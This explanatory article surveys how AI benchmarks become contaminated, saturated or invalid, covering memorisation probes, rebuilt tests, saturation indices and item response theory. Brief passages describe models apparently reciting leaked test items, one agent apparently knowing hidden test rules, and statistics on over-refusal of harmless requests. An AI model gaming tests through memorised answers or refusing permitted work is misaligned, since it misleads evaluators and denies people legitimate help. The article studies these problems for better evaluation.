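The web search is a poor guide to what a particular model has memorised. It found no HumanEval tasks, yet ERNIE could recite nearly all of them. ERNIE's training data may have included the benchmark's own files, since the model often wrote out items in their original order. But a model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the items.

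This probe can also produce false positives. All four models reproduced 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model given one sentence can work out the other, so Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of leaking.

They then recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjusted score is a minimum, because it assumes the model would have failed every item it can recite. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score dropped from 98.6 to 14.2 percent, but only 14.6 percent of the items had not leaked, so it answered about 97 percent of those correctly. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives roughly 86 percent for the unleaked items and 92 percent for the leaked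 ones.

Contamination may have inflated ERNIE's score by more than that six-point difference. If the whole test file was in the training data, ERNIE was also trained on the remaining items, even though it didn't reproduce them. The probe can't determine how large the inflation was.

There is similar evidence for agents. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of Terminal-Bench 2, asks the agent to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions don't give them. A musician might guess conventional ranges, so this example alone is not decisive. But Qin and colleagues, repeating an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, found possible hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI judge identified these cases, so some may be mistakes.

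### Testing for a familiar order

Other tests look for statistical traces of exposure. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's items. If the items are in random order, a model that has never seen them would assign that order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. A model trained on the published file may do so because it has learned which item follows which.

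Oren and colleagues split a benchmark into blocks. For each block $i$, they compared the log-probability that the model assigns to the published order with the average for shuffled versions:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order})$$

If the average of $s_i$ over all blocks is clearly above zero, the model has probably seen the file. Unlike most other methods, this test has a known rate of false alarms. To find out what it can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times and some that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little sign of widespread contamination.

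This test can miss contamination if the developer shuffled the items or if they were scattered through the training data. It can also raise a false alarm if the published order was not random, such as when similar items are grouped together. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) tested open models on a group of multilingual benchmarks and reports a positive result for every model except one version of Gemma. That result depends on the assumption that the benchmarks were in random order.

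The order test also requires log-probabilities, and companies that offer closed models disclose few or none. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output. The model predicts a word in a document, first without context and then after being shown extracts from similar documents in the same dataset. Context usually helps with unfamiliar text, but it can make predictions worse on memorised text because the model could already predict what came next. In a patent text from one model's training data, context corrected 2 predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong. In a newer patent, it corrected 10 and made one wrong.

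Lau and colleagues tested the method on 11 models with known training data. Their score correctly ranked pairs of datasets, one that the model had seen and one that it had not, about 95 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a method based on reciting text. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the method may partly detect differences between old and new text. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results for commercial models as mainly exploratory.

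### How much exposure adds to a score

None of these tests measures inflation. One way to measure it is to expose a model deliberately. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 four-option database and programming tasks. The correct option depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out, so an unexposed model could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the other half. Every task therefore had one exposed and one unexposed copy of each model, which rules out the possibility that the exposed tasks were easier.

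Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. The gains were nearly the same after Singh paraphrased the tasks, so rewording a leaked benchmark doesn't necessarily remove the advantage. Gains on real benchmarks may differ in size, though. A model can often solve a mathematics problem without having seen it, so memorization can add less. The effect also depends on choices such as how often the training data repeats each fact (32 times here).

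Once a model is trained, evaluators can compare its scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. In well-known early tests, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Chance can't explain a difference that large. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because newer problems may be harder or cover different topics, and the cutoff date is often uncertain.

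### Building the test again

The strongest design is to write a new test by the original recipe and see whether the scores hold up. Even then, a drop has several possible explanations. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separated them as follows, written here in terms of accuracy:

$$A_{old} - A_{new} = \underbrace{(A_{old} - A_{D})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(A_{D} - A_{D'})}_{\text{different items}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{new})}_{\text{chance}}$$

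$A_{old}$ and $A_{new}$ are a model's accuracy on the two tests. $A_D$ is the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of items like the old ones, and $A_{D'}$ is its accuracy on an endless supply like the new ones. The middle term covers harder items and other changes in the test's content.

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs from Flickr, the site that supplied the originals. They used photographs from a similar period and had crowdworkers check them with the original instructions. As mentioned earlier, models scored 11 to 14 percent worse on the rebuilt test but kept nearly the same ranking. A rebuild of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images, gave a similar result, with scores falling 3 to 15 percent.

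With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals, despite their efforts to match them. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would predict, since researchers had tuned their models on the original images for a decade and the newer models had had more opportunity to overfit. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

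Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found out why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had matched the images by selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object. With only about ten judgments per image, these frequencies were imprecise, and some of Flickr's many unclear photographs got a high frequency by luck.

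Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that came up heads each time, the two piles look identical. Flipping them again would reveal the difference, but looking at the old results again would not. In a simple model of the process, the matched set is a mixture in which only a share

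$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

of the images have the intended quality, while the rest are like ordinary Flickr candidates. Here $n$ is the number of judgments per image, and $k$ is larger the more alike the candidates are. With $n = 10$ and $k = 4$, 29 percent of the images would be ordinary candidates.

Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgments per image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to about 3.6, so most of the apparent failure to generalise came from the way the new test was built.

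Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did the same for GSM8K. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models. They matched it to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. Then 14 people who had not written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.4 from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. Because this measurement was not used for matching, it avoids the problem with the coins. With so few people, it could only rule out a large difference in difficulty.

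Some models scored up to 8 percent worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Unlike on ImageNet, the drops were concentrated in certain families of models, especially Phi and Mistral, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. If GSM1k were harder, most models should have done worse, so overfitting is a better explanation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised it. GSM8K had therefore overstated how good some models were compared with their rivals, though it was fairly accurate for the leading models.

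The overfitted models could still do mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 percent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had also seen GSM8K problems but were good enough to solve new ones. One reason is that the largest Mistral model showed no loss, even though its developer seems unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training data.

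### Tests that renew themselves

Writing a new test by hand is expensive, and the result starts to age as soon as it is public. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated the work for mathematics. A language model turns each problem into a template, a program that picks new values and a program that calculates the answer. This produces any number of fresh variants at almost no cost. Experts checked all 220 competition-level items used in the comparison and accepted every one. The results for 16 models were:

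| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh variants | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 |
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 |

Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used, so it serves as a control. If rewriting alone made hard problems harder, scores should have fallen there too. The drop was also about twice as large for the AIME problems that had been in circulation longer. The most natural explanation is that the models were already familiar with the AIME problems. Model rankings on AIME 2024 stayed broadly similar (correlation 0.81), but GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth to twelfth.

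The main weakness is that each AIME year has only 30 problems. Cheng and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points for the 2024 drop, but this accounts only for differences between models, and another 30 problems might have given a different result. Competition authors also choose their numbers carefully, and changing them may remove a shortcut, perhaps more often in one year than in another. Cheng and colleagues propose a more decisive test, which is to make variants of a problem set published after every model's cutoff. If familiarity explains the drop, scores should be no lower on those variants than on the originals.

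Other projects keep adding new items. LiveBench uses recently published questions and updates them frequently, and LiveCodeBench continually collects programming problems, as Singh describes. Xu and colleagues checked 880 LiveCodeBench items and found none in their web text. But scores from different months may be based on different items, so a lower score could mean that the new items are harder. Evaluators can account for this by rerunning older models on the new items.

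Epoch AI explains that Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. This keeps the fixes out of the projects' public code. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents 642 cleaned-up tasks from the earlier benchmark. The repairs address faulty tests, but they don't help if a model has already seen an issue in training.

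New tasks may soon become familiar to models. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Overfitting could explain these drops, or the modified tasks could be harder, and there is no control like Beyond-AIME to distinguish between the two explanations.

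### Keeping the questions private

A simpler way to prevent contamination is not to publish the items. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend withholding a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules but publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American college admission test, as an example to follow. Its questions stay confidential, but the College Board publishes test specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

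Test questions are harder to keep private with AI than with students. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send every question to the company that runs it, and the company could store the questions. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the hidden items regularly. Even hidden or constantly changing questions don't prevent every kind of gaming. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users supply new prompts, and published only the strongest.

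The larger drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't check it. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a private test of grammar and translation, acknowledges that independent researchers cannot rerun its exact items. They have to rely on the published method, some sample items and a comparison with human annotators. Publishing only the design would not have revealed the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders could read both its tests and its instructions, which is how they found tests that contradicted the instructions.

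Private tests also require trust in whoever runs them. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret, but it also sells training data to model developers. Truong and colleagues worry that this data could resemble the test and give Scale's customers an advantage. Even if that never happens, outsiders can't verify that it hasn't. A government body such as NIST has less of a conflict of interest, though its answer keys can contain mistakes too.

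Some people would rather publish everything and keep adding new items, while others think only secrecy can protect a test from models that can memorise so much. Zhang and colleagues took a middle course with GSM1k, keeping it private but promising to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95 percent. A deadline like this protects the items while the scores matter most and lets outsiders audit them later. It would work better if independent reviewers could also examine a sample of the items confidentially before the release, because otherwise people may rely on a faulty answer key for a year or more.

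## Judging whether a benchmark still separates models

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best scores on it as 99.2, 99.0, 98.3, 98.2 and 98.2 percent. The first and fifth scores differ by one percentage point, or five problems. Even if every problem is sound and no model has seen any of them before, the test can't show which of these models is best at mathematics.

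Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy, and later models' scores may spread out again. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a benchmark whose stagnation ended. The definition deliberately omits human performance because human baselines are often missing and a test can still separate models that outperform people.

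### An index of saturation

To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and divide it by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Saturation is high if $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. It is low if $S$ is below 0.3 and very low if it is below 0.01.

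The exponent $\alpha$ is the unusual part. An ordinary standard error uses the number of items $n$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Akhtar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 so that the index doesn't depend too strongly on the size of the test. A benchmark with 500 items then counts as if it had about 22.

This choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 80.9 percent on 500 items and the fifth-best scores 78.0 percent:

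| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 22 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| $R$ | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Index | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

Going from 0.5 to 1 raises the index to the power $\sqrt{n}$, so the label can change completely for real benchmarks too. MATH-500's index falls from 0.92 to 0.14. All five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through in detail would drop by at least one category, and LiveCodeBench would go from high saturation to very low.

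The default setting exaggerates the noise. With 500 items and a top score of 80.9 percent, a benchmark counts as highly saturated unless the scores of its five best models span at least about 7.5 points. Related items do reduce a test's effective size, but usually by much less than the default assumes. In the earlier example of a reading test with five questions on each of 100 passages, the 500 items were equivalent to about 227 independent ones.

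Setting $\alpha$ to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because luck alone pushes the best and worst of five scores apart. If five equally good models had independent errors, the typical gap between first and fifth would be about 1.6 standard errors. The index would then be around 0.07, which wrongly suggests that the benchmark separates them well. The models actually answer the same items, so luck separates them less, but the formula doesn't account for that either. A paired comparison avoids both the exponent and the assumption of separate tests, but it needs item-level results, and the public leaderboards that Akhtar and colleagues had to rely on mostly give only totals.

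The index also doesn't check the second condition in the definition. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, where the top models score about 79 percent, gets an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation. A high index therefore means that the leading models' scores are close together, whether or not higher scores are possible.

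### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They selected most of them from developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, requiring each to appear in at least five reports. They added others to cover particular designs, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-nine of the 60 were highly saturated, including 14 in the very high category. This count would be lower with $\alpha = 1$, and it describes well-known benchmarks rather than benchmarks in general.

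They also looked for properties associated with saturation. Larger test sets had lower indices, which they attribute to finer measurement. That is reasonable, but the result is partly due to the formula, which includes the number of items. A larger test therefore gets a lower index even if the scores are identical.

Age is a less certain factor. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that considered nine kinds of factors together, which can reveal an effect that other factors hide in a simple comparison. But a regression with so many factors and only 60 benchmarks is weak evidence for the slides' claim that "cumulative exposure" drives convergence.

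The most surprising finding is that private tests were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list private test sets under "Myth Busting" as a safeguard that doesn't work. The evidence is weaker than that heading suggests, since no more than eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even with eight, the difference between the shares of private and public benchmarks that were saturated would have had to be about 37 percentage points to be statistically significant.

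Akhtar and colleagues' data contain some mistakes. They list GPQA Diamond with 564 items, but it has 198. Correcting this raises its index from 0.80 to 0.88 but doesn't change its category. One of their two lists of the 60 benchmarks includes MBPP and VizWiz, while the other has GLUE and FrontierMath instead. VizWiz consists of questions about photographs, though the study was meant to cover only text.

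Even if private tests saturate as often as public ones, that would not be a reason to publish test questions. Secrecy is meant to stop models from learning the answers, and a model can also reach the top of a private test by getting better at the task. Scores can differ considerably between the public and private parts of a benchmark. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports that GPT-5 solved 23.1 percent of the public tasks and 14.9 percent of the tasks from private commercial code. Scale AI considers the lower score a more realistic measure of generalisation, though the commercial code may simply be harder.

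Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as those with free-form answers. Multilingual tests seemed less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This may be the most useful finding for people who build tests, though Akhtar and colleagues caution that age could still explain part of the difference.

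### What a plateau can mean

When scores stop rising, the models may have mastered the task, the items they still fail may be faulty, or the test may have too few useful items to reveal differences between models. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with an index based on total scores, but they often can with records of which model solved which item.

If models have mastered the task, they should do equally well on new items of the same kind. Models met this test on GSM8K, averaging about 95 percent on both the original problems and new variants in the work by Cheng and colleagues described earlier. The plateau on school mathematics problems therefore mostly reflects real success.

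Strong models tend to fail the same faulty items. OpenAI suspected this was happening when progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, and its audit found 82 faulty problems among the 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other problem would score 83.6 percent, so the best model at the time, with 80.9 percent, seemed close to a limit set by the faulty problems.

Models can sometimes score above a false ceiling, however. An Anthropic model has since reached 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Even if it solved every other problem, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged faulty. It may have guessed what the tests required, or learned it in training. A score well above the share of sound items is therefore a reason to examine the passes, especially since the earlier slowdown might have been mistaken for a limit of the models.

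If a test has too few useful items, the leading models fail different ones, and their order changes when evaluators run the test again or replace some of the items. The number of useful items can be much smaller than the total. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, shows why. It gives the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $z$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

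If a model has probability $p$ of solving an item, the item contributes $p(1-p)$ to the test's information about the model's ability. This is 0.25 for an item the model solves half the time, but only about 0.02 for one it solves 98 percent of the time. A test of the easier items would need about 13 times as many items to measure ability equally well. Adding items therefore helps little unless they are hard enough for the models being compared.

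The necessary records exist for some benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* page provides 80,924 responses from 192 test-takers on 89 items, reports the fit of a version of the Rasch model to them, and marks the benchmark as saturated. Twenty-two test-takers had the same result on every item, so the Rasch model can't assign them a finite ability.

Plateaus well below the maximum are harder to explain. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared saturation indices for different types of task. Highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores far below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated. Majumdar thinks this may reflect ambiguity in the task itself, and defines a reliability ceiling

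$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the desired output $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of it that the prompt $X$ removes. For arithmetic, $R^*$ is 1, because the question determines the answer. For a short story it is lower, because the prompt doesn't say what a particular reader likes. Some of the missing information can be supplied, for example by describing the reader's preferences, but Majumdar argues that part of it has no definite value.

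The pattern in the writing benchmarks fits this theory but doesn't prove it. The same scores could result if all current models were mediocre writers, or if graders rarely gave full marks. An evaluator could have several people compare the models' texts with good human ones. If the judges consistently prefer the human texts, the models can still improve. If they disagree about which texts are better, ambiguity is the more likely explanation.

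### How quickly benchmarks saturate

When Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23 percent of the public tasks, and the older GPT-4o solved 4.9 percent. According to OpenAI, the best score then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. At that pace, a benchmark that takes half a year to build can lose more than half of its room for improvement by the time a careful audit of it appears.

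GPQA lasted longer. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said on the organisation's podcast that it came out at the end of 2023 and was only really saturated two years later. He credits the work of the experts who reviewed each question and tried the questions from one another's fields. Some mathematics benchmarks that were also meant to be hard were saturated as soon as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared.

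A benchmark can also start to saturate before its release. Tom Adamczewski, Burnham's colleague, developed MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. The model can run the original program but can't see its source code. Models had already saturated many of the early tasks while he was still working on the benchmark. They had reimplemented a text converter of about 16,000 lines, a job he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. They had not yet finished programs of around 100,000 lines, though he suspected they would with a larger token budget.

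MirrorCode's advantage is that it can be made harder without changing its design. The same set-up works for a ten-line utility and, in principle, for software with tens of millions of lines. The harness can also affect how much room a benchmark has left to separate models. On ARC-AGI-3, two leading models nearly tied with an adapter but were far apart with the standard harness.

Burnham thinks that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He considers even a benchmark that models solve completely on the day of its release informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. He recommends trying a few hard tasks before spending months on a full benchmark. Adamczewski expects tests to become more expensive, but thinks that knowing what AI can do will also become more valuable.

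Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can be a good sign if the test is valid and the models have mastered what it measures, but they worry about people who go on using the scores. Akhtar and Reuel point out that regulators often can't update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider saturation on a test with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a capability has been settled. Burnham's argument is convincing for someone tracking progress, who can move on to the next test, but less so for a regulator whose rules name the old one.

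### Getting more information from a saturated test

One option is to remove the items that no longer distinguish between models. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a task counted as saturated if every model in the latest generation of each family solved it in all five attempts. Only two tasks were removed for this reason, while 19 others needed repairs to their instructions, environments or tests. Dropping a task that all the latest models solve lowers their scores without changing their order, so it saves computing time but doesn't make the remaining tasks more informative.

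Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, tried to separate models by comparing the quality of their answers, since two programs can pass the same tests even when one is better written. For each task, a language model sorts the answers of eight AI models into rough tiers and then judges them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The judge follows fixed principles and a checklist, which another model makes more specific after each round. For a HumanEval task about whole numbers, for instance, the checklist came to include whether the program rejects 3.0, which the original had covered only in general terms.

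Chen and colleagues compared the tournament's ranking with one in which a language model judged every pair. On HumanEval, GSM8K, MMLU and a test of tool use, the rank correlations were between 0.83 and 1.00, and the winner was the same each time. The tournament needed about 12 calls to a model per task instead of 28, and cost $59 instead of $174 on HumanEval.

These figures show that the tournament is a good substitute for judging every pair and needs fewer comparisons, but they don't show that either ranking is correct. Both rely on AI judges, which may share a preference for a certain style. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wider spread of scores doesn't make a ranking valid. On GSM8K, the ranking by accuracy and the ranking from judging every pair had a correlation of −0.57. This could be chance, since there were only eight models and their accuracy was nearly equal. It could also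 mean that the judges reward something other than correct answers, such as clear explanations. Such qualities may be worth measuring, but GSM8K wasn't built to test them, and a ranking based on them would need its own evidence of validity.

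## Comparing benchmarks with one another

A benchmark can separate models clearly and still rank them by a quality it wasn't meant to measure. To find out what a ranking reflects, researchers give the same models several tests and compare the rankings. Tests of the same phenomenon should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different phenomena should agree less (discriminant validity).

### The pattern that valid tests should show

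In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both at once, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. An evaluator measures at least two phenomena, each with at least two methods, and tabulates the correlations between all the tests. This invented example has two phenomena, reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests, and two formats:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, free text | Refusal, multiple choice | Refusal, free text |
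|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning, multiple choice** | (0.95) | | | |
| **Reasoning, free text** | **0.80** | (0.93) | | |
| **Refusal, multiple choice** | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| **Refusal, free text** | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.70** | (0.88) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two runs of the same test. The bold numbers are correlations between tests of the same phenomenon in different formats. In a valid set of tests, they are high and clearly exceed the other correlations between tests. The correlations between tests that share only a format (0.35 and 0.30) are slightly higher than those between tests that share neither format nor phenomenon (0.15 and 0.10), so format has a small effect here. If the two multiple-choice tests had correlated at 0.80 and the two reasoning tests at 0.35, the scores would mostly reflect how well models handle multiple choice.

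Reliability matters because noise weakens every correlation:

$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{r_x r_y}$$

Here $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If both are 0.5, two tests of the same ability correlate at only 0.5. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure different things unless both are reliable.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues adapted this idea to existing benchmarks, which don't form such a neat grid because nobody planned them together. They collected 17 capability benchmarks, covering reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation, and 39 safety benchmarks, covering seven concepts: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. Because the original papers describe what they measure in different ways, the researchers gave similar benchmarks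 a common label. They then tested 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items per benchmark.

The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models gave their answers in the expected format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, called for a single-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 items require a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

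Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but the average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower. Some pairs for refusal, safety detection and bias had correlations near or below zero.

The safety benchmarks may define the same word in different but legitimate ways, so weak agreement doesn't prove that they are bad. Some bias benchmarks penalise a model for treating groups differently, while another, which tests "difference awareness", rewards a model for doing so where the context calls for it. A model that always ignored group membership could do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Desai and colleagues compare such concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate with one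 another. An average of several bias tests might be useful in the same way, but a reader could not infer one test's score from another's.

Except for summarisation, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated about as strongly as those with the same label. For example, reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests, so the results don't support treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

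### One ability or two

Rankings use only total scores, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks. They used the Rasch model described earlier, a one-parameter item response theory model in which the chance that model $m$ solves item $i$ depends only on the difference between the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $z_i$. For each pair of benchmarks A and B, they fitted one version in which each model has a single ability for both benchmarks and another in which it has separate abilities, $\theta_m^A$ and $\theta_m^B$.

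Suppose a model's ability is 1 on benchmark A and −1 on benchmark B. On items of difficulty 0, it succeeds 73 percent of the time on A and 27 percent on B. A single ability of 0 would predict 50 percent for both, which is too low for A and too high for B. If the two abilities are nearly equal, estimating them separately barely improves the predictions.

The researchers hid 20 percent of the answers, fitted both versions to the rest and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much AUC rose when each benchmark had its own ability.

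| Benchmarks compared | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

A gain of 0.012 means that the second version puts about 12 more of every 1,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in the right order. Using separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge helped less than using separate abilities for the different reasoning tests, which agrees with the rankings.

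The largest gain, 0.062 between refusal and over-refusal, may come from one tendency that the two kinds of test score in opposite directions. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on one kind of test goes with a low score on the other. The version with a single ability can't represent an inverse relationship. Desai and colleagues mention reversing the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but don't mention reversing those of over-refusal benchmarks.

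*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. The researchers analysed answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found a common factor, which they call refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal, correlate at 0.89 and are at one end of this factor, while OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, is at the other.

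Their work also reveals a weakness in the one-parameter model, which assumes that every item separates strong from weak models equally well. They fitted a version with a second parameter for each item, its discrimination $a_i$:

$$p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - z_i)}}$$

When a model's ability goes from one unit below an item's difficulty to one unit above, its chance of success rises from 12 to 88 percent if the item's discrimination $a_i$ is 2, but only from 45 to 55 percent if $a_i$ is 0.2. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. If the items in A discriminate more sharply than those in B, using two separate abilities instead of one can improve the predictions even when both benchmarks measure the same thing, because the models' abilities can then spread out more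 on A. Some of the smaller gains in the table could have this cause.

Knowing how well each item discriminates also allows shorter tests. An evaluator can pick items that discriminate well and whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability, then update the estimate after each answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full score on several benchmarks with only about ten items chosen this way. A short test like this measures the same thing as the full benchmark and has the same flaws.

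### The effect of format

Format influenced the rankings that Desai and colleagues compared, sometimes more than the subject did. BBQ's questions about gender agreed much better with its own questions about race than with another benchmark's questions about gender, which is the opposite of what one would expect if "gender bias" were one coherent thing. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

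They also studied how the grading of models' answers affects agreement between the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text answers. In a regression that distinguished three formats, sharing a format had about twice the effect on agreement between two benchmarks as sharing a label such as "refusal" (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the regression distinguished only between benchmarks that use an AI grader and those that don't, the effect of the label disappeared.

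That last result is less striking than it seems because the regression can't separate the effect of having an AI grader from the effect of testing refusal. Among these benchmarks, all the tests with an AI grader measure refusal, and SGBench-mcq is the only refusal test without one. Campbell and Fiske's grid avoids this problem because it includes every combination of phenomenon and format. A researcher could separate the two effects by writing more multiple-choice refusal tests and having an AI grade free-text reasoning.

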